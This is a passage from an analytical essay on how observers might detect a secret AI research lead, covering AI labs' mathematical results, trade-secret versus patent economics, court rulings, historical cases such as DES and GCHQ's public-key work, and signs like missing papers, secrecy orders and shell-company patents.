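Anthropic had started on the Riemann hypothesis before OpenAI published its partial result, so the last row of the table is also not a simple case of catching up. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that by early September, an unreleased research version of Claude had improved a related bound that mathematicians had worked on for decades. It used about 60 subagents for a day and a half and produced 31 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes, roughly 4,000 times as many. This shows how much the companies' token use on a single result can vary, but the problems were too different to show whose model was better.

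Tao reports that Alpöge again used an internal model to prove the full hypothesis in November. An observer in October who saw only OpenAI's hundreds of new results might have concluded that Anthropic was far behind. Williams reports that skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Clay prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

Google's results, such as the nine Erdős problems it reported in May, attracted less attention. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano posted two papers, totalling 261 pages, on 2 and 3 December. In them, Gemini 4 agents prove part of a 1984 conjecture by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra about class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in certain number systems.

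In February, Google's agent did about as well as OpenAI's when both companies tried the same ten research problems, but Google would rank third on famous problems alone. Google may have fallen behind since February, spent less on famous problems, or published fewer of its solutions. All three companies had internal systems that outsiders could not test, so the order in which they published is a poor guide to their relative abilities.

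## Judge which inventions can earn money while kept secret

A company can earn money from a discovery without disclosing it if rivals can't work it out from what the company sells. An observer who finds no unusual patents, papers or launches should therefore ask which kinds of invention the company could be using in secret, and for how long.

### What a buyer can learn from the product

Suppose an AI develops a new electrolyte for a battery company, along with a drying schedule that reduces the number of defective cells. A rival can buy a battery, cut it open and analyse the electrolyte within weeks, but it can't find the drying schedule, because a cell dried the new way looks like any other good cell. The rival may notice that the battery has become cheaper, though a better supplier or a price war could have the same effect.

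Economists call the electrolyte a product innovation and the drying schedule a process innovation. How much a buyer can learn depends on what the company hands over:

| What the company sells | What a buyer can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A medicine | Its active ingredient, uses and known side effects | How the company found it, and many details of how it makes it |
| A battery or chip | Its materials and structure | Temperatures, timings and machine settings in the factory |
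| A program that customers install | What it does and, with effort, how it works | The tools and data behind it |
| An online service | Its answers, speed and price | The software on the company's own computers |
| Ordinary goods from a better factory | Their price and quality | The whole process |

Better methods of analysis can move an invention from the last column to the middle one. *Secrecy and Patents*, a study of American trade secret law, gives the example of the periodic table, which made chemical products easier to reverse-engineer and chemical inventions easier to describe in a patent. AI that is good at finding software flaws should also be good at working out how installed programs work, so they may become harder to keep secret. An online service is safer, although rivals can still train their own models on its answers.

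### How companies protect their inventions

The best-known evidence on how companies protect their inventions comes from a 1994 survey of American manufacturers, reported in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) contacted 3,240 research laboratories, received 1,478 replies and analysed 1,165 of them, leaving out the smallest businesses. Laboratory managers estimated the share of their recent inventions for which each method had effectively protected the company's competitive advantage. They chose from five bands, such as 10–40%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

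| Method | Products | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Lead time (being first) | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Manufacturing facilities and know-how | 45.6% | 43.0% |
| Sales and service | 42.7% | 30.7% |
| Patents | 34.8% | 23.3% |

The columns add up to far more than 100% because companies often protect one invention in several ways. Secrecy and lead time are tied for products, within the survey's margin of error, but secrecy is clearly first for processes.

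Secrecy scores no higher for processes than for products, probably because of timing. As Cohen and his colleagues point out, a company can keep a product secret until launch and then switch to a patent, aggressive marketing or its head start. With a process, it can rely on secrecy for years, and every other method works less well. Patents are less effective because it is hard to catch a rival copying a process inside its own factory. One chemical company researcher told the team that if a process is "difficult to police, we'll take a second look before patenting".

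Drug companies rated patents effective for 50% of their products, compared with 27% for semiconductor companies. Yet even the drug companies rated secrecy effective for 68% of their processes, nearly twice the share of processes for which they rated patents effective. When asked in the survey why they had not patented their most recent unpatented invention, companies most often said that rivals could legally invent around a patent, and 24% said their main reason was how much a patent application would disclose.

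These figures count inventions, not the money they earn, so a company that protects only a tenth of its inventions by secrecy could still earn most of its profit from that tenth. Companies' views of secrecy also change over time. Cohen and colleagues compared their 1994 survey with a similar one that Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) ran in 1983, covering 33 industries. Among methods of protecting products, secrecy ranked first or second in no industry in 1983 but in 24 in 1994. Japanese managers who answered the same questions in about 1994 rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods, so an observer should not assume that a Japanese company hides as much as an American one.

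Newer American data also show that patents are not the main form of protection. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) used Census Bureau surveys from 2008 to 2015, designed to represent all businesses except farms and the very smallest firms, and found that companies on average considered patents less important than other forms of protection. Few companies patent anything, but those that do account for an overwhelming share of research spending. OpenAI, which spends heavily on research but hardly patents at all, is therefore unusual.

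Surveys cover only what managers are willing to report, and there is no register of secrets to check their answers against. A UK government review of trade secrets calls the evidence base weak. For a particular invention, it is more useful to work out what its owner would gain from keeping it secret.

### The choice between secrecy and a patent

Suppose an invention earns a profit of π a year while nobody else can use it. The owner values future profit less than profit today, and discounts it at a rate r a year. The rediscovery rate, λ, is the yearly rate at which the owner expects to lose the secret through a leak, reverse engineering or a rival's independent invention.

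The chance that the secret survives for t years is e^(−λt), and each dollar of profit at that point is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. Adding up the expected profit over all future years gives:

**value of secrecy = π / (r + λ)**

A patent lasts for T years and protects a fraction θ of the profit. The fraction is usually below 1 because rivals invent around the patent or copy the invention without getting caught. The patent's value is:

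**value of a patent = θπ(1 − e^(−rT)) / r**

If r is 0.1, T is 20 and θ is 1, the patent is worth 8.65 times the yearly profit. A secret that could never leak would be worth 10 times the yearly profit, but secrecy is the better choice only if λ is below about 0.016. The owner would have to expect the secret to last 64 years on average. Weaker patents make secrecy attractive much sooner:

| Share of profit the patent protects (θ) | Value of the patent | Secrecy is worth more if λ is below | Average life of a secret at that rate |
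|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.65π | 0.016 | 64 years |
| 75% | 6.48π | 0.054 | 18 years |
| 50% | 4.32π | 0.13 | 7.6 years |
| 25% | 2.16π | 0.36 | 2.8 years |
| 10% | 0.86π | 1.06 | 11 months |

The battery company would probably patent the electrolyte and keep the drying schedule secret. Rivals can analyse the electrolyte, so λ might be 1, and a patent on it is easy to enforce, so θ might be 0.8. Secrecy would then be worth 0.9π and a patent 6.9π. For the drying schedule, λ might be 0.1 and θ only 0.3, which makes secrecy worth 5π and a patent 2.6π. These numbers are invented, but in general secrecy is more attractive when outsiders can't see an invention in use, because the invention is harder to copy and its patent is harder to enforce.

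#### How far behind the rivals are

The rediscovery rate depends on how many rivals there are and how good they are. If five companies are working on the same problem and each would need ten years on average, λ is 5 × 0.1, or 0.5, and the secret lasts an average of two years even if nobody leaks it. The owner should then add the yearly risks of leaks and reverse engineering.

If rivals are about six months behind, λ is 2 and secrecy is worth 0.48π, less than half a year's profit. A patent that protected 6% of the profit would be worth as much. If rivals arrive after exactly six months instead of at random, secrecy is worth 0.49π, which is nearly the same.

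If rivals are five years behind, λ is 0.2 and secrecy is worth 3.3π, so a patent would have to protect at least 39% of the profit to match that. A company therefore has more reason to choose secrecy as it pulls further ahead, and its disclosure share could fall because its lead has grown. An observer should be most cautious about treating a missing burst as evidence against a lead when other signs, such as an exceptional amount of computing, suggest that the lead is large, and when the company's business depends on processes rather than products.

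#### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that yearly profit stays constant until the secret gets out or the patent expires, but in a fast-moving field an invention also becomes obsolete. If its profit shrinks by about 30% a year, the owner can allow for this by adding 0.3 to r. A patent that protects half of the profit is then the better choice only if λ is above 0.40, compared with 0.13 before. The later years of the patent are worth little, so the owner gives up less by not having one.

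The formulas also assume that the owner's profit falls to zero once a rival has the invention. That may be roughly right for a product whose price collapses. But a company that uses a process to cut its own costs keeps saving money after rivals learn to do the same, unless competition forces it to pass all the savings on to customers. Secrecy protects only the profit that depends on being the only user, so π should include only that part, which can be much smaller than the total.

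Neither formula includes the cost of protection. Patents cost money to obtain and defend, and one communications equipment manufacturer told Cohen's team that "one advantage of secrecy is it is cheap". Secrecy may cost more for an AI company that has to guard against foreign intelligence services, or whose researchers work more slowly because they can't talk to one another. Companies can also patent some elements of an invention and keep others secret, as chemical companies sometimes do, so a published patent may not disclose everything that matters.

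#### If a rival patents first

The most dangerous assumption is that a rival who rediscovers the invention will merely compete. The rival could instead patent it and try to stop the original inventor from using it. Suppose a fraction p of rediscoveries lead to such a patent, and each one costs the original inventor K in damages, licence fees or rebuilt factories. Secrecy is then worth:

**(π − λpK) / (r + λ)**

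If r and λ are both 0.1 and nobody else patents the invention, secrecy is worth 5π, more than the 4.32π from a patent that protects half of the profit. If half of rediscoveries lead to a patent, and each of those patents costs the original inventor five years' profit, secrecy is worth only 3.75π and patenting is better.

*The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) discusses a related argument by Kultti and colleagues that a patent may protect a lead less well than secrecy does, but also protects a company when others make the same invention independently, which secrecy does not. Simultaneous discovery should become more common if many companies buy access to the same AI and ask it the same questions. Even companies that dislike patents would then have a reason to file, and filings could surge without anyone having a lead.

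### The legal price of waiting

The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as limiting who can see it and requiring employees and suppliers to sign confidentiality agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy* explains that this protection has no fixed term. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret, but not a rival who invents the same thing independently or works it out by taking apart a legally bought product.

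In the United States, an owner that waits can also lose the right to a patent, because an inventor generally has one year from the first sale to file an application. In *Helsinn Healthcare S. A. v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc.* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a sale can count even if the buyer must keep the details of the invention secret. The drug company Helsinn had given another company the right to sell a 0.25 mg dose of an anti-nausea drug, on condition that it kept Helsinn's information confidential. Helsinn applied for a patent on the dose nearly two years later.

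In *Celanese International Corporation v. ITC* (2024), the Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning to processes. Celanese used a secret process in Europe to make the artificial sweetener Ace-K, and sold the sweetener in the United States more than a year before it applied for patents on the process in September 2016. When Celanese tried to use the patents against a Chinese competitor, the court held them invalid. It quoted a 1946 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that an inventor "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly".

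Celanese (2024) asked the Supreme Court whether this rule should apply even when nobody could discover the process by studying the product. The Court declined to hear the case in April 2025, so the ruling stands (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *No. 24-635*, 2025). Mondaq's *On sale bar remains unchanged under AIA* notes that other countries generally treat secret commercial use differently. A company that has sold goods made by a secret process for three years may therefore still be able to patent the process in Europe. If an American company started filing process patents abroad but not at home, an observer would have reason to suspect that it had used those processes for some time.

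These rulings limit how a company can patent inventions it has kept secret. It can leave a discovery unused for years and still apply for a valid patent, if nobody else has published or patented it. Once it sells the results, it has about a year to choose between patenting and secrecy. But an examiner may not know about past sales. The patent office granted Celanese's patents, and they failed only when the company tried to enforce them. A burst of filings could therefore include processes that the applicant has used for years, whether or not the patents would survive in court.

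#### When someone else gets the patent

An inventor's secret sales can destroy its right to a patent, but they usually don't stop a rival that independently discovers the same process from patenting it. Under the US prior-user defence, someone who was already using the invention commercially in the United States, in good faith, can continue to do so despite the rival's patent. Internal commercial use counts, as does selling goods made with the process.

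The use must normally have begun at least a year before the rival filed, so the defence is least helpful to an owner whose rivals are close behind. If λ is 2 and whoever rediscovers the process files for a patent at once, the chance that a rival will file within the first year, before the defence is available, is 86%. If λ is 0.13, the chance is 12%. Use in a foreign factory doesn't count, and a discovery that has never left the laboratory has had no commercial use.

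An owner that wants to avoid this risk without applying for a patent can publish the invention. Others can then use it but can no longer patent it. A company might do this with a process that gives it only a small advantage over its rivals. The publication is evidence that the company made the discovery, but readers may learn little from it about the discoveries the company considers too valuable to give away.

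### Google's scheduling formula

On 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced an AI system that improves algorithms and disclosed that Google had been using one of the system's discoveries for more than a year. The system uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the highest-scoring ones. Google had applied it to Borg, which assigns computing jobs to Google's machines.

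Borg can waste capacity by filling a machine's memory while much of its processor stays idle, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that ranks the machines available for a job. If c is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory, the formula is:

**score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)**

The last two terms favour machines on which the job would take similar shares of processor and memory. A machine with c = 0.5 and m = 0.5 scores −3, while one with c = 0.2 and m = 0.8 scores −5.25, so Borg would rank the first higher. Google tested the formula on past data in a simulator before using it across its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

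For a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing, a 0.7% saving would be worth $350 million a year. No customer could have discovered the formula by using Google's services, and a saving of that size would not stand out from the ordinary changes in a large company's accounts. The main risk was a leak, since the formula is short enough for a departing engineer to memorise.

Google could publish the formula without losing much. The company had tailored it to its own workloads, so rivals could not expect the same gain, and Google's own saving would continue after publication. In the model's terms, only a small part of the yearly benefit depended on secrecy. Publication also helped to advertise AlphaEvolve, which Google Cloud now offers to outside customers. One of them, FM Logistic, reports a 10.4% improvement in its warehouse routing. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve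 also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, cutting errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Google may earn more by selling the tool widely than by keeping all of its discoveries private.

Outsiders can still check whether Google tried to patent the formula. Google was using it before 14 May 2024, and if that use counts as commercial exploitation, Google had to file any US patent application within a year of starting. Patent offices would normally have published such an application by mid-November 2026. If none appears, that would suggest Google relied on secrecy, although it could also have asked the US office not to publish, or doubted that it could patent an AI-written formula.

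The announcement shows that a leading AI company can use a valuable discovery for more than a year without any public sign of it. But 0.7% is a modest gain. If a company cut its computing costs by half, it would have to either explain much higher margins to investors or lower its prices, and rivals would start to ask how it had cut its costs.

### IBM's cipher

A company can sell a product openly while hiding the knowledge behind it. In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and its central computer. The work led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 and published in full. Coppersmith (1994), one of IBM's designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had known by 1974 about a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis,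 and had built DES to resist it.

DES combines bits of a message with bits of a secret key through an operation called XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who doesn't know the key k can compare two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way. The key then cancels out:

**(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b**

The attacker follows how this difference is likely to change over the cipher's 16 rounds of scrambling. With enough pairs of messages, the pattern reveals parts of the key. IBM chose the cipher's substitution tables to make useful patterns very unlikely. This attack on DES therefore needs the target machine to encrypt more than 10^15 bytes (about a million gigabytes) of messages that the attacker has chosen.

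After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret because they would have revealed the attack and weakened the country's advantage in code-breaking. Parts of the method appeared in open research in 1988, and a full version followed in 1990. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes how to break an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer, and a 15-round version faster than by trying every key. DES itself has 16 rounds.

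The secret had lasted 14 to 16 years, which implies a rediscovery rate of about 0.06 or 0.07 per year. At that rate, secrecy would be worth more than a patent that protects half the profit, but less than one that protects all of it. A single case can't establish a typical rate, and IBM kept the secret for national security rather than profit. The secret may have lasted partly because few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s. An AI that can run thousands of attempts at once would make such a long delay much less likely today.

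Outsiders did have clues. Coppersmith notes that researchers worked out several of the design rules from the published tables, and many people suspected that the unexplained choices hid a weakness the designers could exploit. The designers did know something that outsiders did not, but it was not the weakness people suspected. An observer who finds a product with unexplained features that work remarkably well should consider hidden research as an explanation, but may not learn what that research was until someone else repeats it.

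### GCHQ's public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970, James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ proposed that the recipient could instead publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997, and according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*, it released two of Ellis's 1970 papers only much later.

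Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, academics who knew nothing of GCHQ's work, published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the method now known as RSA, which Cocks had already found in essentially the same form. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes public-key methods as the foundation of the security protocols regularly used on the internet.

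| Discovery | Found at GCHQ | Published by others | Years kept ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | 1970 | 1976 | 6 |
| The RSA method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 |

The average is four years, which corresponds to a rediscovery rate of about 0.25 per year. A company in GCHQ's position would have earned more from a patent that protected only a third of the profit than from secrecy. MIT, where the RSA inventors worked, patented their method in the United States, and companies paid to use it. GCHQ had found the method first but earned nothing from those sales.

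An observer who relied on publications in 1977 would have concluded that American universities led the field and that GCHQ had contributed nothing. GCHQ had been several years ahead, but it lost that lead without ever producing a burst. Its work and IBM's became known because people who had kept the secret eventually disclosed it. Other organisations may have made discoveries that nobody has yet disclosed or repeated, so the known cases probably understate how long a secret can last.

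## Look for inventions that are being withheld or disguised

An organisation that hides its discoveries may still leave signs of them. It may stop publishing on a subject it used to cover, or register its inventions under other names. But researchers also stop publishing because they have changed jobs or because their employer doesn't want to help competitors. An observer has to consider these ordinary reasons before treating a gap in publications as evidence of an AI research lead.

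### The missing fission papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium atoms split without any neutrons hitting them. Their instrument kept registering fission after they removed the neutron source, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. American physicists did not respond to the discovery. Igor Golovin, who worked with the future head of the Soviet bomb project, later said this silence had helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books quotes the remark from a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

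By 1942 Flerov was in the armed forces. He found that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, and he correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. Flerov warned that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work.

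Flerov's inference probably mattered much less than espionage. Soviet intelligence had learned of large British and American projects shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, those reports led the Kremlin to take more interest in its nuclear scientists. The museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's letter, and according to the review, the letter probably would not have been enough by itself. The spies' reports came months earlier and described the projects directly, whereas missing papers could not show how far the Americans had got. At most, the missing papers independently supported the spies' reports, which a foreign power could have planted.

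An obvious innocent explanation for the gap was that physicists had moved to other war work. This had already happened in the Soviet Union in 1941, when most physicists moved to other military projects and nuclear research stopped. An American who searched Soviet journals for new fission research in early 1942 would presumably have found very little, but would have been wrong to infer a Soviet bomb project.

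Flerov had better grounds for suspicion. The United States did not enter the war until December 1941, so war work was a weaker explanation for the silence that followed his 1940 discovery. He also knew the subject well enough to expect a response from other physicists, while someone who only counted papers would not have known to expect one.

### How complete a silence has to be

The Poisson model from earlier can show whether a gap is too long to be chance. If an observer expects an average of μ papers in a period, the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ):

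| Papers expected | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 7 | 0.09% |

The chance of seeing no papers at all is therefore as low as one in a thousand only if the observer expected about seven. If the normal output is 20 papers a year, a year with seven or fewer would be equally surprising. As with bursts, the test needs to be stricter when papers appear in clusters. The observer can also detect a silence only after the usual disclosure lag, because papers submitted earlier continue to appear.

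More basically, a drop in published papers can reveal secrecy only in a field where researchers were already publishing. Flerov could notice the gap because physicists had published openly on fission before they stopped. If a company's AI opened up a new field and the company kept it secret, no publication count would fall.

### What wartime secrecy orders hid

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered applicants to keep about 11,200 inventions secret, about one for every 25 patents filed. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used archives to identify about three-quarters of them. The office still issues secrecy orders, which stop it from publishing an application or granting a patent, but they are now far rarer. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 orders and received 5.8 million applications, a rate of about one in 5,000.

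The wartime orders were concentrated in a few fields. Officials hid 45% of the cryptography applications that were filed between 1939 and 1945 and eventually became patents. In the year with the highest share, they hid 71%. For radar, the figures were 38% and 61%. An outsider who counted new patents in these fields would have seen a decline when they mattered most. But applications in all fields also fell by nearly half, because companies had moved people and money to war production, so even a large decline could be explained without secrecy.

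#### Tracking new words

Gross wanted to know whether the orders had really kept technology out of public view. Nobody can count secret conversations, but new technologies often need new words, so he tracked those:

1. He listed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in a patent title between July 1940 and June 1945. (A stem covers related forms of a word, such as singular and plural.)
2. He separated the nearly 100 stems that came from secret patents from the rest.
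3. For each year from 1935 to 1955, he measured how often each stem appeared in the full text of non-secret patents and in the books that Google had scanned.
4. He left out stems that had already been common and compared how the use of the two groups changed.

He found no difference between the groups before 1945. When the government lifted most of the orders that year, the use of words from secret patents jumped relative to the others, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. Words from the many applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no such jump in the book data. This suggests that the secrecy caused the delay, although the government had other security measures in place.

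The test measures public discussion, so it can't rule out that an enemy knew about the inventions, for example through a spy who stole a radar design. It does show that a government can keep thousands of inventions out of the open literature for several years, even in a country with a free press and with hundreds of companies involved. An AI company would usually have fewer people to keep quiet, but it couldn't imprison them for talking.

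Nobody could have run this test during the war, because it needs the list of secret patents. Observers today can use it mainly to recognise old secrets when they come out. If a company suddenly publishes many papers full of new terms that the authors treat as already familiar within the company, the work probably began long before.

#### Better inventions, fewer successors

Patents that had been secret later received more than one and a half times as many citations as a typical patent of the same type and year. Officials had picked out the more important inventions to keep secret, so the published patents understated both the quality and the quantity of wartime research.

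Secrecy also reduced the work that built on these inventions. To separate this effect from officials' choices of which patents to keep secret, Gross compared secret patents from early in the war with those from 1945, which had been hidden only briefly. Later patents by companies without government research contracts were nearly 15% more likely to cite the 1945 group, after adjusting for the same difference among ordinary patents. The gap was largest for inventions that followed three or four years later, and then it faded. He found no such effect for contractors, who could sometimes get permission to share their work. Slowing rivals' follow-up work would give a company with an AI research lead another reason to keep its discoveries secret.

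Some of the companies affected changed what they patented for years, so a fall in patents can outlast the secrecy that caused it. Consider two companies without government research contracts, one with all its wartime applications in a field made secret and the other with almost none. Gross's estimates imply that the first was about 40 percentage points less likely than the second to patent anything in that field between 1946 and 1950, allowing for their pre-war records. The effect was still visible in the late 1950s. He can't be sure whether such companies invented less or relied more on trade secrets. He leans towards less invention, because small companies reacted most and he would expect large ones to change their legal strategy faster.

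Inventions in secret patents were also largely missing from product catalogues during the war. Gross searched five catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont, published between 1938 and 1956, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. Around 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. Du Pont may have held back its own products or been unable to license other companies' inventions. An observer who checked product launches for inventions missing from the patent record would have found the same gap.

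### Secrecy orders in force today

If a US government agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. The office can continue to examine the application but does not grant a patent.

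The table's figures through 2024 come from the patent office, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures come from *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026). Private inventors are those who neither work for the government nor have a contract with it.

| Fiscal year (to September) | Orders in force | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
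|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | – | 18 |

The 356 new secrecy orders in 2024 were nearly three times the previous year's number and would easily count as a burst. Squires' filing figures imply about 466,000 new applications that year, so the patent office made roughly one in 1,300 secret. That is about four times the 2005–15 rate, but only a fiftieth of the wartime rate.

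The surge is poor evidence of a secret AI research lead at a private company. None of the orders was imposed on a private inventor. The Navy requested 168, up from 55, and the Air Force 113, up from 43. Orders covering classified information rose from 8 to 94. These changes could reflect more military research, stricter reviewers or the clearing of a backlog. A contractor's AI may have produced some of the inventions, but the figures can't be used to identify them.

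The number of orders in force is even less informative. Only about one in 18 of the orders in force at the end of 2024 was new that year, and some older ones may cover technology that no longer matters. Two cryptographic inventions from the 1940s stayed secret until 2000. The orders also vary in severity. Some mainly restrict exports and let the owner discuss the invention for legitimate business purposes, while others require the owner to treat it as classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

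Outsiders can't tell which subjects the government is hiding either, because the list reviewers use is classified. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that the last version outsiders can read, from 1971, included chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats. Lifting a secrecy order doesn't reliably reveal the invention. The government lifted 77 orders in 2018, and when the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of those inventions had since been patented, the patent office said it had no record of it.

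Secrecy orders also miss inventions that companies keep as trade secrets, since they cover only inventions that someone wanted to patent and the government wanted to hide. They could cover many more commercial inventions if the government widened their purpose. In 2012 the patent office asked whether it should also use them to protect "economic security", and business and legal groups objected. Under such a policy, a country leading in AI-driven research could order its companies to hide commercially valuable discoveries, and its patent record would look weaker as its lead grew.

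A strict secrecy order can't always remove what an inventor has already made public. American law lets inventors disclose an invention and still apply for a patent within a year, and Nestor argues that changes to these rules in 2013 made secrecy orders less effective. An observer who suspects that applications are missing should therefore look for earlier papers and talks by the same researchers.

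### Companies that stop publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the story, which relied on seven current and former research scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One of the scientists could not imagine the company now releasing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

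According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. The two accounts can both be true, because an embargo delays papers without necessarily preventing them.

A publication delay can still cause a gap that is far too large to be chance. Suppose a company publishes four strategic papers a month and then makes every new one wait six months. Outsiders expect 24 papers over the next half year and see none, which has a probability of about one in 26 billion under the Poisson model. The company then publishes four papers a month again, and the new rule accounts for the entire gap.

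A company may stop publishing research because it has made a breakthrough or because it is being commercially cautious. A company that had found a much better way to train AI would hold back the paper, but so would one with a small improvement that gave it a few months' advantage. Even a company that has fallen behind has reason to stop helping its competitors. Google tightened its publication rules while investors worried that it had lost its early lead to OpenAI. Former researchers also said that DeepMind was reluctant to publish results that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals, so some of the missing papers may have described weaknesses.

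The pattern of missing papers can help to separate these explanations. A general policy should reduce papers across a whole area, such as generative AI, whereas a particular discovery is more likely to stop one narrow line of work while the company continues to publish on neighbouring subjects. However, a company could use a broad policy to hide a narrow discovery. If several competitors publish less at about the same time, fiercer competition is a better explanation than a breakthrough at one of them.

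People also stop publishing on a subject because they have stopped working on it. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, have left the company. DeepMind had also moved most of the 29 to other work within a year, including Gemini, nuclear fusion and drug discovery. An observer who saw fewer papers on protein structure could easily mistake these staff changes for a secret advance.

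Departures also make secrets harder to keep. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Even without documents, they know which approaches worked, so the rediscovery rate for a company's secrets should rise when its staff leave for competitors. Strict secrecy may also encourage them to leave. Zeki Data, which collected these figures, thinks DeepMind's publication rules made it less attractive to researchers.

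### Patents and trademarks under other names

An owner can publish an invention but hide their connection to it. Intellectual Ventures, an American company that buys patents and charges others to use them, did this with shell companies, which have little or no business of their own. In *The Giants Among Us* (2012), Tom Ewing and Robin Feldman traced 1,276 of these shells, which held about 8,000 US patents and 3,000 pending applications. Each shell held fewer than nine on average, so a ranking of patent owners would have missed a portfolio that belonged near the top. Ewing and Feldman estimated that the company had between 30,000 and 60,000 patents worldwide.

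Ewing and Feldman spent thousands of hours piecing the network together from public sources. Patent records help because buyers usually register a transfer of ownership, and the documents include addresses and signatures. If dozens of companies with unrelated names have the same address and the same person signs for them, they probably have the same owner. A shared address is weak evidence on its own, since thousands of unrelated American companies use the same registration agents.

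When looking for an AI research lead, the observer also has to check who made the inventions. Intellectual Ventures bought most of its patents, so its portfolio was much better evidence of its money than of its research. A US application must name its inventors even if a shell company owns it. If the inventors on a shell's applications also write papers for a particular AI company, the observer should add those applications to that company's count. Otherwise, a large burst spread over a hundred shells will look like a hundred small companies with one or two patents each.

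#### Trademarks in distant registers

Companies can hide the name of a coming product in a similar way. A company that applies for a trademark in one country has six months to apply in others and keep the original filing date. It can file first in a country whose register outsiders can't easily search online, then wait almost six months before filing at home. Carsten Fink, Andrea Fosfuri, Christian Helmers and Amanda Myers call these "submarine trademarks" in a study of the same name.

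The iPhone is a well-known example that also involved a shell company. Someone applied for the name in Trinidad and Tobago on 27 March 2006. On 26 September, one day before the six months ran out, a company called Ocean Telecom Services applied for it in the United States. Apple announced the phone on 9 January 2007. Cisco, which already owned the name in the United States, sued the next day and alleged that Ocean Telecom was a front for Apple.

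This method's weakness is that the later application has to state where and when the first one was filed. Researchers can search the American register for companies that claim an earlier date from a country where they do little business. Applications under different names that rely on the same first filing probably have a common owner. For the iPhone, the American filing came 15 weeks before the launch, so an alert observer could have had some warning.

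Hidden trademarks are much weaker evidence of a research lead than hidden patents. A trademark filing reveals a name and a broad category of goods, and a company may hide it simply to surprise its customers. A sudden rise in such filings across unrelated categories would be more interesting, because the company could be preparing products well outside its usual business.

### Traces to look for

An observer who suspects that an actor is hiding discoveries can check for three kinds of trace:

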